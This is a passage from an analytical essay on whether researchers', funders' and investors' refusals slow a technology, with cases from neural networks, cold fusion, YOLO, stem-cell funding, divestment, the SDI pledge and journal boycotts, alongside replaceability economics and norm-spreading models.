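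The group lacked computing power and data, and other people supplied both. Video gamers had created a mass market for graphics chips, which are also good at the arithmetic that neural networks need. The web had filled with photographs, and Fei-Fei Li's ImageNet project paid online workers to label millions of them. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained a network on about 1.2 million of these images, using two gaming cards for five to six days. In that year's ImageNet contest, the right label was not among the network's five best guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

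The training method was essentially the one from 1986. The people who had since left the field had not slowed the development of the chips or the supply of photographs, both of which came from industries that had no interest in the debate.

### Cold fusion

A few remaining researchers and some patience are not enough to revive a technology. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that a tabletop cell, with a palladium electrode in heavy water, gave off more heat than chemical reactions could produce, and they attributed the heat to nuclear fusion. Other laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, and most failed. That November a panel advising the US Department of Energy found the evidence unconvincing and recommended against a special research programme.

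Some researchers kept working on cold fusion. They held regular conferences, and in the 1990s Toyota and the Japanese government supported them. A second Department of Energy review in 2004 reached much the same conclusion as the first. Google later paid about thirty researchers to try again, and they reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect.

Believers in cold fusion can reply that preparing the palladium may take a knack the sceptics never acquired, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument seems to support them. MacKenzie describes how such disputes get stuck. Written instructions never fully specify an experiment, so people who disagree about whether an effect exists also disagree about who did the experiment competently. Nuclear tests are different because there is seldom any doubt about whether the bomb went off. But the appeal to a missing knack gets weaker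 with every decade in which the people who supposedly have it can't teach it to anyone else. Cold fusion had published papers, cheap equipment, devoted researchers and occasional rich backers, but nobody ever established that there was an effect to revive.

### What governs revival

| | Written records | Remnant | Cost of inputs | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Few | Almost none of the original makers | No large fall | Yes |
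| Molten-salt reactor | Extensive | Scattered enthusiasts | No large fall | Yes, at small scale |
| Neural networks | Published papers | Small but active | Fell enormously | Yes, with enough computing |
| Cold fusion | Published papers | Active for decades | Already low | Never established |

Only the factor in the last column seems indispensable. NNSA spent money to make up for missing records and people, and China made up for missing veterans with a large team and more than a decade of work. Both needed a sponsor willing to pay for relearning. Reviving neural networks took much less, because the researchers who stayed in the field had kept the skills alive and were ready to use cheap computing when it arrived.

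People who want a withdrawal to last have little control over most of these factors. They can stop training students, which over a generation will make a revival slower, but they can't recall published papers and have little influence over the price of inputs that other industries also buy. A withdrawal is most likely to last where the inputs stay expensive and have few other uses, as with a reactor.

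People can also easily overestimate how much a withdrawal delayed a technology. Forty-three years passed between *Perceptrons* and the ImageNet result, but the researchers who left caused only part of that delay. If the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every two years, it grew about a million-fold between 1972 and 2012. At that rate, Hinton's six-day training run would have taken more than 16,000 years on 1972 equipment of the same price. If everyone had stayed, they would probably have adopted backpropagation several years earlier and then waited a long time for faster computers.

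## How much is lost when one researcher or investor refuses

Most of the researchers who left neural networks in the 1970s thought the approach had failed, so hardly anyone was waiting to take their places. A thriving field has money to hire successors and usually plenty of applicants. Anyone who considers refusing to work in such a field will hear that someone else will do the work if they don't.

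How much is lost depends on replaceability, the share of a refuser's contribution that others supply after the refuser leaves. If replaceability is zero, the whole contribution is lost, while at 100 per cent the refusal changes who does the work but not how much gets done.

The idea became popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. An entry on the EA Forum gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have taken the job otherwise, so this surgeon's choice of career saved fewer than 100 lives. People can use the same reasoning to excuse harmful work. A missile engineer, for example, can say that the next applicant would have designed the missile anyway. MacAskill (2014) argued that every moral theory, not just those that judge actions purely by their results, should count making a difference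 as one important consideration.

*Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) describes a chain of replacements in which each person who fills a post leaves another one empty. If one engineer refuses a missile job and the engineer who takes it used to design heart monitors, the refusal may leave a medical company short of staff without setting back the missile programme.

### How a labour market absorbs a refusal

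Suppose 1,000 chemists are working on the sleep pill, and 100 of them resign on principle. The laboratories offer higher pay to replace them. This draws in chemists from other fields, but the laboratories also drop some of the posts because each one now costs more.

How far each of these goes depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when wages rise by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply, *n*, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when wages rise by 1 per cent. Let *s* be the percentage of suppliers who withdraw, and *w* the percentage by which wages then rise:

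- the number of jobs on offer falls by *e* × *w*
- the number of willing workers falls by *s*, then recovers by *n* × *w*

Wages stop rising when the two numbers match, which happens when *e* × *w* = *s* − *n* × *w*. Rearranging gives:

- rise in wages: *w* = *s* ÷ (*e* + *n*)
- fall in employment: *e* × *w* = *s* × *e* ÷ (*e* + *n*)

With *s* = 10 per cent, *e* = 0.5 and *n* = 1.5, wages rise by 10 ÷ 2 = 5 per cent, and employment falls by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 per cent. Newcomers replace 75 of the 100 chemists who left, so replaceability is 75 per cent, and the other 25 jobs disappear. The laboratories' total wage bill rises by about 2.4 per cent, even though they employ fewer chemists.

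Other elasticities give very different results:

| Situation | *e* | *n* | Fall in employment if 10% withdraw | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many outsiders can do the work | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5% | 75% |
| Demand and supply respond equally | 1 | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| Few outsiders have the skills | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8.3% | 17% |
| Employers will fill every post at any wage | 0 | 1.5 | 0% | 100% |

"Someone else will" is strictly true only in the last row, or where outsiders are so plentiful that wages needn't rise. The same arithmetic works in reverse when someone joins a field. 80,000 Hours' career analysis *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* concludes that one new worker adds between zero and one job, and exactly half a job when demand and supply respond equally. It suggests the figure is less than half in banking and consultancy, where people can easily move to other industries,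 and more than half in charities, where staff want to be there too much to leave over slightly lower pay.

If losing 1,000 workers would change the market, each person who leaves should expect, on average, to have a thousandth of the total effect. A laboratory usually doesn't change its plans because one chemist has left, but some of the 1,000 departures must have led an employer to raise pay or cancel a post, and nobody can know in advance which ones.

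The harder problem is that economists seldom know the elasticities. 80,000 Hours cites studies of how readily nurses move to a hospital that pays more, whose estimates of *n* range from 0.1 to 3.8. If *e* is 0.5, those estimates imply that between 12 and 83 per cent of the withheld work would stay undone. The formula shows what replaceability depends on, but economists can rarely use it to calculate replaceability for a particular job.

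### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats workers as interchangeable. If the 100 chemists who resign are the best in the field, 75 average newcomers won't replace three-quarters of their work. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), which revised the organization's earlier advice, similarly argues that people who are a good fit for a job are probably not especially replaceable. It adds that anyone relying on the opposite conclusion needs a much more detailed analysis of the job.

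In a team, the loss also depends on whether anyone else can do the same work. If only one chemist can purify the compound, that chemist's departure may leave ten colleagues with nothing to test, so the project loses far more than one person's work. The departure may hardly matter if a second chemist can do it.

Some employers, unlike buyers in an ordinary market, hire every qualified person they can find. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that hasn't turned anyone away for lack of a vacancy. If a qualified applicant refuses, no one is waiting to take the place. At the other extreme, British medical schools have a roughly fixed number of places and more qualified applicants than they can take, so a student who declines a place changes who becomes a doctor but has little effect on how many do.

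Elasticities also change with time, so the same refusal may cause a serious shortage at first and almost none later. In the first month after the resignations, the laboratories can recruit only people who already know the chemistry. Five years later, they can hire graduates who chose their courses because the pay was good.

Finally, the formula is an approximation for small withdrawals. If 90 per cent of the people able to do the work refused it at any wage, the formula would predict a 22.5 per cent fall in employment. An exact calculation with the same elasticities gives 44 per cent, with wages roughly tripling. If everybody refused, the formula would still predict a fall of only 25 per cent, although nobody would be left to hire. So each refusal reduces employment more as more people join in, and the last few refusals have far more effect than the first few.

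### Joseph Redmon and the next YOLO

Joseph Redmon's departure from computer vision was a nearly pure case of refusal. In 2016 Redmon introduced YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that finds and labels objects in images fast enough for live video, and two improved versions followed. On 20 February 2020 Redmon announced on Twitter that the research had stopped, because the military applications and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore". The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* predicted no fourth version, at least from Redmon.

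Nine weeks later, Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao (2020) published *YOLOv4*, reporting that their detector was 10 per cent more accurate than Redmon's third version and 12 per cent faster. They kept part of Redmon's design and built the new detector so that anyone with a single ordinary graphics card could train it.

Nine weeks is too short to recruit a successor and do the research, so Redmon's replacements were almost certainly already doing the work before the announcement. They also had little to relearn. Clark (2020), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 201*, attributed YOLO's popularity to its speed, good documentation and open-source code, all of which made it easy for someone else to continue.

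According to *YOLO26* (2026), a review of the software's history, developers have released 11 more versions since Redmon stopped, compared with three in the four years before. One company, Ultralytics, has produced several of them, starting with YOLOv5 in 2020 (*Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025)). These counts don't prove that the refusal had no effect, because several rival groups now use the name and some versions differ only slightly from the last. Redmon might also have produced something better than any of them. But it would be hard to argue that his refusal has noticeably set back object detection.

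Redmon had claimed that people would not develop facial recognition if enough researchers thought about its broader impact. One person's departure can't test that claim, and his showed only that he couldn't hold back the work alone.

Some researchers thought Redmon should have stayed and used a respected position to raise awareness, or worked only on something like medical imaging (Synced, *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*, 2020). Redmon later did something close to the second. *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) lists Redmon among the lead developers of a model that interprets satellite images, which the Allen Institute for AI offers to charities for purposes such as conserving mangroves and monitoring food supplies. Even if Redmon's refusal hardly set back surveillance, it freed a very able researcher to do this work.

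### What happens when leading scientists die

Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied the deaths of eminent researchers to learn how replaceable such people usually are, which a single case can't show. They chose deaths because these have little to do with how well a field is doing. Comparing scientists who quit with those who stay doesn't help much, because scientists may quit when their field is already in decline.

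In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. They matched each of about 5,000 of the scientists' co-authors with a similar researcher whose eminent co-author had lived. After a death, the co-authors' output, weighted by how heavily cited the journals were, fell by 5 to 8 per cent. The effect took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of fading.

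These scientists had an average of 47 co-authors each. If all of them lost 5 to 8 per cent of their output, the combined loss was roughly the work of two to four people, in addition to the dead scientist's own work. Co-authors who worked on the most similar topics lost the most. Co-authors whose eminent colleague had connections to federal grant panels lost no more than the others, so Azoulay and colleagues think output fell because the co-authors lost a source of ideas rather than influence.

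That result covers only the people around the scientist, so it may overstate how hard the scientist is to replace, since other people may take up the field's work. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at the fields themselves. It identified the narrow subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had been publishing before they died, between 1975 and 2003, and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

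After a scientist died, their collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while non-collaborators published 8.6 per cent more. By the fifth year, non-collaborators had fully made up for the collaborators' decline. Most of them had done little or no work in the subfield before, and they were less likely to build on the dead scientist's papers. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up in the most cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent.

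It seems that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. The scientists probably weren't actively keeping them out, because only three of the 452 had sat on the funding panels in their last five years, and only three had edited journals in that time. The most newcomers arrived where the scientist had been especially accomplished. Fewer seem to have come where the surviving collaborators were close-knit or held influential positions.

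This is discouraging for an eminent researcher who hopes to slow a field by leaving it. The researcher's closest colleagues may never fully recover, yet the field as a whole can carry on, possibly with better ideas. But quitting differs from dying, because a scientist who quits can publicly explain why and may persuade some outsiders to stay away. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to "big science", where a few large teams with very expensive equipment make up the whole field, as they do in particle physics and, increasingly, in frontier AI. Outsiders to particle physics need access to an accelerator, whereas an outsider with a new idea about cell biology can start work in an ordinary laboratory.

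### When the US government limited stem-cell funding

A funder who refuses can be much harder to replace than a scientist. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to lines (populations of cells that keep reproducing in the laboratory) that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but those who also held federal grants had to do that work in a physically separate laboratory. Most of the permitted lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them of little use for treating patients.

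Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the funding limit prevented. They counted how often American and foreign authors cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, then did the same for founding papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. They needed these comparisons because stem-cell research was new and growing everywhere, so a count of American papers alone would not have shown the limit's effect. RNA interference had also taken off in the United States in 1998 and seemed about as important, but no such limit applied to it. If American stem-cell work fell behind foreign work by more than American work on RNA interference did, the policy was probably the cause.

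By this measure, American research on the cells fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American researchers largely caught up from 2004 to 2007. Scientists at the leading universities recovered almost completely, apparently because they could find other sources of money. Those who worked with foreign partners were also less affected.

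The estimate probably overstates what the world lost. It compares American output with foreign output, so if laboratories in Britain or Israel took up work that Americans had dropped, the American shortfall would look larger even though the work was still being done.

Even so, a condition on one funder's money had a large effect for two or three years, even though that funder, the federal government, still spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. Replacing the restricted federal money took time because donors had to decide to give and universities had to build and equip separate laboratories, whereas Redmon's successors needed only a graphics card and a copy of the code.

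### Selling shares

Investors who disapprove of a company usually sell its shares, which is among the weakest forms of refusal. The company received its money when it issued the shares, so a later sale between investors takes no money from it.

Selling shares can still hurt a company indirectly. If enough people sell, the share price has to fall before others will buy. The company must then offer new investors a higher return, so its cost of capital rises and some projects are no longer worth doing. Berk and van Binsbergen derived a formula for the size of this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025). It depends on how much of the market's money belongs to investors who avoid the targeted companies, how many companies they target, and how closely those companies' returns move with other companies' returns.

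In the United States, socially conscious investors hold less than 2 per cent of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The returns of the avoided companies move very closely with those of the rest, so other investors need very little extra return to hold a few more of the avoided shares. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that avoiding these companies raises their cost of capital by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or $44,000 a year for a company with $1 billion of capital. They also found negligible effects when companies joined or left a widely used index of socially responsible shares.

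The result doesn't depend much on the 2 per cent figure. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* also gives a result of 8 basis points, based on a trade group's much higher estimate of ethical investment, which the researchers considered inflated. That would cost the same company $800,000 a year, still very little for a business of that size. The researchers think more than 80 per cent of the market would have to take part for the effect to be significant.

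For investors, the *n* in the labour formula is enormous, because almost anyone with money can buy a share, and a buyer needs no training and no knowledge of the company beyond its share price. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan studied the best-known test, the boycott of South Africa under apartheid, and found little visible effect on South Africa's financial markets or on the share prices of companies that did business there. This was partly because most of these companies did little of their business in the country. The boycott may still have put political pressure on the government.

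### Why lenders are harder to replace than shareholders

Banks that stopped lending to coal companies seem to have had much more effect. Daniel Green and Boris Vallée found that when a coal company's usual banks adopted policies against financing coal, other lenders did not fully replace the lost loans, so the company borrowed less and became more likely to close some of its facilities.

A loan gives a company money directly, and when it falls due, the company has to repay it or find a lender to refinance it. A lender must also know the borrower well enough to judge whether it will repay. A bank that has worked with a company for 20 years has knowledge that a new bank would need months to acquire.

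There are also far fewer large banks than shareholders. If eight shareholders out of several million refused, no one would notice. Suppose ten banks each provide a tenth of a company's loans. If one leaves, each of the others has to lend only 11 per cent more to make up the difference. But if eight leave, the remaining two must each lend five times as much, and banks limit how much they will risk on a single borrower.

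How much is lost when one person refuses depends less on how brilliant or famous they are than on whether anyone else has the skills, equipment and money to carry on, and how long others would need to get them. The influenza pause of 2012 held because hardly anyone outside it could do the experiments, whereas Redmon was one of a great many people who could improve an object detector.

Supply that is concentrated now may not stay concentrated. If coal remains profitable, high interest rates will eventually attract new lenders, including some that specialise in what banks avoid. Berk and van Binsbergen expect other investors to step in whenever a project is worth financing. They are probably right about large, open markets, but a company that has to repay its loans this year can fail before new investors arrive.

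### Who is left after the cautious leave

Even a fully replaceable person can change a project by leaving, because the replacement may behave differently. People who resign over the dangers of a technology are likely to be more worried about them than those who stay. Their successors were willing to take the jobs they gave up, some because the resignations had raised the pay. The project may then have as many staff as before, but less careful ones.

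Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers, three of whom worry about safety, and each of the three has an independent 50 per cent chance of objecting to a dangerous experiment. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. If two of them leave and are replaced by people who would never object, the chance drops to 50 per cent, and the laboratory is still just as able to do the experiment.

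Berk and van Binsbergen point out that investors who sell shares on principle probably care more about the company's conduct than the buyers do, so each sale passes votes to someone less likely to use them to change the company. They recommend that concerned investors keep their shares, or buy more, and use the votes.

These arguments rest on how we expect people to behave, and the actual effect may be smaller. The new researchers might be as cautious as those who left, particularly if the resignations made them think about the risks. Worried people who stay also don't always speak up, as with Nixon's science adviser and the supersonic airliner. If a cautious researcher would have kept quiet too, the project loses no restraint when they leave.

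The balance between lost capacity and lost caution therefore depends on the person's job. When a technician with rare skills but no say over which experiments go ahead leaves, the project loses a lot of capacity and very little caution. The head of a safety committee may look easy to replace, but may be the only person there who would have refused to approve an experiment.

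## How norms among researchers spread, and which pledges were kept

Joseph Redmon quit computer vision by himself, and other people carried on with the work. A refusal has more effect when most of a field joins it, because employers then run out of replacements. But few researchers feel strongly enough to leave by themselves. More might leave if they expected their colleagues to leave too, and to think badly of anyone who stayed.

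### What a norm is

In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri says a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and prefer to follow it as long as they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they ought to. Some people will care what others think they ought to do only if breaking the rule might bring gossip, open criticism or exclusion.

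A private conviction doesn't depend on other people in this way. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist whose moral objections led him to leave the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb (Gronlund 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*). If there had been a norm against continuing, his colleagues would have felt some pressure to leave as well. His colleague Victor Weisskopf later wrote that "the thought of quitting did not even cross my mind" (Bridger 2011, *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*).

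Brushing your teeth is a habit. Nearly everyone does it, but you would carry on if you heard that your neighbours had stopped.

A law can also exist without a norm. Bicchieri imagines a society that outlaws bribing officials, but where bribery is still common and tolerated even though many people sincerely condemn it. We can't safely predict that someone there who condemns bribery will refuse to pay a bribe.

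One way to identify a norm is to ask whether people would still follow the rule if they learned that everyone else had stopped. Rotblat and the tooth-brusher would continue, and the police could still arrest a briber, but a person who was only following a norm would probably stop. This dependence on what others do makes norms useful where each person gains by breaking a rule but everyone gains if all keep it. It also makes norms fragile, because people who see others breaking the rule go back to acting in their own interest.

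### How a refusal spreads

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this in 1978. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person joins them. Suppose 100 chemists are working on the sleep pill, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The chemist with threshold 0 resigns whatever the others do. The chemist with threshold 1 sees that resignation and follows, then the chemist with threshold 2 sees two resignations and follows, and so on until all 100 have resigned.

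If the chemist whose threshold is 1 is replaced by one whose threshold is 2, the chemist whose threshold is 0 still resigns, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two resignations. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet 99 people who would have left now stay. A visitor might conclude that the first laboratory was full of principled people and the second had one eccentric, although their staff hold almost identical views.

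Real groups are probably less delicate than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in what individuals do can make the outcome less sensitive to such small differences. In the stalled laboratory, suppose each of the 99 remaining chemists has a 1 per cent chance each week of leaving for some unrelated reason, and that the others count this as a resignation. The chance that at least one leaves in a given week is 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or 63 per cent. Any one of these departures makes two, and the resignations start again. Within four weeks the chance is 98 per cent. (These thresholds are very evenly spaced. If nobody had a threshold between 10 and 40, one stray departure would not be enough to close the gap.)

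People can usually see who has resigned, but not what the others think. The economist Timur Kuran called hiding unpopular views "preference falsification", and used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People can also misjudge each other even when they have no dictator to fear. Bicchieri mentions interviews from the early 1970s in which Oregon landlords all said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but thought only half of other landlords would. If researchers are similarly wrong about their colleagues, an anonymous survey could start a wave of refusals without changing anyone's opinion of the work.

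In an experiment published in *Science* in 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues tested how large a determined minority has to be to change a group's norm. They put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, they paired off the members of a group to name a face in a photograph, and both members of a pair earned money if they chose the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people instructed to insist on a different one. Minorities of about 25 per cent or more won over the rest of their group, while smaller ones failed.

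That figure is a poor guide to resignations, though it is often cited in arguments about social change. The players only wanted to match each other and didn't care which name they gave the face. Bicchieri would call this a convention, which nobody has a selfish reason to break. A chemist who gives up a salary because a quarter of the laboratory has done so makes a much larger sacrifice, and the determined minority who resigned first also have to support themselves.

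Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who study international politics, described in 1998 how norms spread in three stages. Campaigners first promote a norm, and many norms never get past this stage. If a critical mass of governments accepts it, roughly a third in their account, others join quickly, partly to protect their reputations. Eventually people take the norm for granted.

### The pledge against missile-defence money

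In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon known as Star Wars, to stop nuclear missiles with satellite-based interceptors and lasers. Two years later its managers began offering grants to academics. According to Gronlund, they explained that their office was "trying to sell something to Congress" and that a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would be something real to sell.

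Many physicists thought the plan unworkable and dangerous. In June 1985 Gronlund and David Wright began circulating a pledge at Cornell not to seek or accept SDI money, as Physics Today reported, and physicists at the University of Illinois started a similar one. By the end of September, 53 of 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* put the national total in May 1986 at 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, with majorities in 59 physics departments. The signers included 57 per cent of professors in the top 20 departments, according to Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*.

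If a quarter or a third of a profession were enough, this should have been a triumph. Yet the programme kept growing, as the figures in the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* show:

| Fiscal year | President's request ($bn) | Congress approved ($bn) | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
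| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |

One reason is that university physicists were not doing most of the work. Simon Worden, an SDI official, pointed out that very little of the research was basic, and thought that only a small percentage of the country's technical and engineering people had signed the pledge. Some academics were also willing to take part, and had sent in nearly 2,000 applications by August 1985, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*. At Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in contracts (Physics Today).

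Refusals by researchers at government and industrial laboratories might have had more effect. But these researchers had little control over their funding, so for some of them a pledge would have meant promising to resign. Organisers there circulated a letter to Congress instead. A professor with other grants had much less to lose by signing the academic pledge, but still took some risk. A senior Pentagon official, Donald Hicks, had told senators he was not keen to fund outspoken opponents of the department's aims.

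Nobody seems to have counted how many signers later accepted SDI funding. Those who did might not have faced much disapproval. In a random telephone poll of 549 physicists, 54 per cent thought SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent disagreed, but 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on it, the kind of work that signers had promised to refuse. In Bicchieri's terms, a signer could expect many colleagues to follow the rule but could not be sure that the others thought it should be followed.

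The organisers wanted to influence Congress as well as withhold labour. Vera Kistiakowsky, a physicist at MIT, warned in a newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986) that officials would present many university grants as strong university support for SDI. William Shurcliff, who had led the campaign against the supersonic airliner, polled members of the National Academy of Sciences and openly planned to use the answers against SDI. Of the 530 who replied, 461 opposed the programme and 20 supported it.

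The pledge may have had some effect. Before it existed, Congress was already cutting the president's requests by about a fifth. Congress then cut the 1987 request by a third, in the first budget it settled after the organisers announced their total. But that request had also grown by $1.1 billion, Congress was trying to reduce the deficit, and within two years it was approving a larger share than before the pledge.

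President Bill Clinton cancelled SDI in 1993. Gronlund credits the surge of expert opposition, although the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 had already removed most of the programme's purpose. Missile defence continued under another name and received $2.8 billion in 1994, as much as in 1986.

Something similar had happened during the Vietnam War, when protests made military research unwelcome at several leading universities. Bridger describes how the Pentagon's Project THEMIS distributed $88 million in three years to universities in 42 states, and deliberately chose departments that had done little defence work. The government already wanted to spread research money around the country, so the protests were at most part of the reason. But some universities saw the protests as an opportunity to attract military contractors. In 1970 the president of Northeastern University, in Boston, told contractors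 that by hiring its students they could avoid "many of the extremist attitudes" found elsewhere.

Funding was harder to replace than professors. Pentagon funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. *Retreating from Science*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, links the cuts to fewer university scientists, fewer new PhDs and less research output. Political pressure contributed to the cuts, so protesters may achieve more by changing a funder's mind than by turning down its grants.

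### The boycott of Elsevier

In January 2012 the mathematician Timothy Gowers announced that he would boycott Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, over its prices and its efforts to restrict access to research. Others set up a website where researchers could promise not to publish in Elsevier's journals, review for them or edit them. Nearly 16,000 people signed, and more than 80 per cent of them promised not to publish.

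Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, checked whether the signers kept that promise. They searched for the later publications of about 1,000 signers in chemistry and psychology, and found:

- 37 per cent had published, but never with Elsevier
- 23 per cent had published with Elsevier
- 19 per cent had apparently published nothing
- 21 per cent could not be identified

Among those who had published at all, 23 ÷ (23 + 37), or 38 per cent, had broken the promise within about four years.

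Some signers had excuses for publishing with Elsevier. A junior co-author may have little say over where a paper goes, and a few signers had made an exception for this in advance. Others may not have realised that Elsevier owned the journal *Cell*. On the other hand, Heyman and colleagues may have missed some broken pledges, because they could not see the papers that Elsevier had rejected and gave signers the benefit of the doubt when the dates were unclear.

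They also didn't compare the signers with researchers who had never signed, so the figure may make the pledge look weaker than it was. Suppose Elsevier publishes a fifth of the papers in a field, and a researcher who ignores the boycott writes five papers in four years. The chance that at least one appears in an Elsevier journal is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If the signers would otherwise have behaved like this, the pledge changed what many of them did. But people who sign a boycott may already have been avoiding Elsevier.

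The missing papers made little difference to Elsevier. Heyman and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 signers, a tiny fraction of the world's researchers, were clearly keeping the promise across all subjects. They compare the boycott to a social dilemma, in which each signer does best by publishing in a prestigious Elsevier journal while the others hold out for reform. The bad publicity probably achieved more. Elsevier soon withdrew its support for a US bill to restrict open access, and in 2015 the editors of its journal *Lingua* resigned together and founded a rival.

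Dutch universities had more success by acting as institutions. In 2014 the minister responsible, Sander Dekker, set a target of making 40 per cent of Dutch scientific publications free to read by 2016 and all of them by 2024, according to Unlocking Research's *Dutch boycott of Elsevier a game changer* (2015). When talks with Elsevier stalled, the universities asked Dutch academics to resign as editors of its journals. The two sides soon agreed to make Dutch articles open access gradually. Critics thought the terms were poor, but the universities had more bargaining power than a chemist acting alone because they had a subscription contract to negotiate.

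### The boycott of Nature Machine Intelligence

Machine-learning researchers tried a boycott in easier conditions. In 2018 the publisher of *Nature* announced a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, that would charge readers. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, organised a statement whose signers promised not to submit to, review for or edit the journal. More than 3,000 people signed, including some of the field's best-known researchers.

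They gave up very little by making the promise. They already published mostly at conferences, whose papers anyone could read, and they had their own free journal. About 40 editors of an older journal, *Machine Learning*, had resigned in 2001 to support the free journal.

The new journal appeared anyway in January 2019 and became prestigious. No count of broken promises like Heyman and colleagues' seems to exist for this boycott. But the journal could have succeeded even if every signer had stayed away, because it also attracted people who apply machine learning to medicine, biology and robotics, many of them from fields where publishing in a subscription journal was normal. The statement probably strengthened a norm of open publishing among people who already followed it, and had little influence on anyone else.

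### Editing human embryos for birth

The norm against creating gene-edited babies has held up better, though scientists have never had to rely on it alone. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment as reckless. He lost his university post, and in December 2019, after a third edited child had been born, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

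Before the announcement, several American scientists had known or suspected what He Jiankui was planning, and none had raised a public alarm. They may have disapproved, but he had no reason to think they would act on it. After the reaction to the births, anyone planning something similar had reason to think other scientists would.

Researchers made no mass pledge in this case. The best-known appeal, published in *Nature* in March 2019, had only 18 signatories, who wanted a global moratorium on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Much of the restraint came from laws. A survey that Françoise Baylis and colleagues published in 2020 found that 75 countries prohibited this use, and China has since made it a specific crime. In the United States, Congress stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such trials. The norm is therefore a mixed case on the two-question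 test. It also covers only a narrow act, and laboratories in many countries can still edit embryos for research.

By late 2025 nobody else had announced a birth from an edited embryo, so by that measure compliance was excellent. But editing could still alter the wrong genes or change only some of an embryo's cells, so even an ambitious doctor had good reason to wait.

Investors were becoming interested by then. In 2025 a company called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and at least two other start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, had similar aims. Months earlier, in May, three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium. Preventive said it would not go ahead unless the research showed that editing was safe. If the research does show that, the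 objection most scientists share will no longer apply, and it will become clearer how many of them oppose editing babies for other reasons.

### Solar geoengineering after SCoPEx

The taboo on solar geoengineering had weakened by 2009, but opposition to outdoor experiments remained strong. Harvard researchers planned one called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would eventually release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust into the stratosphere to see how the particles behaved. In 2021 they wanted to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected, as did environmental groups. An advisory committee recommended postponing the flight, the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

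Nobody seriously thought so little dust would affect the climate. Opponents feared that small experiments would lead to larger ones and weaken efforts to cut emissions. In January 2022 more than 60 scholars published an appeal for governments to agree not to use the technology, fund its development or allow outdoor experiments, and several hundred more academics later signed. Most of the signatories had never planned such experiments, so we learn little from their compliance. The Harvard team did not share the signatories' view, but it stopped because it needed other people's cooperation.

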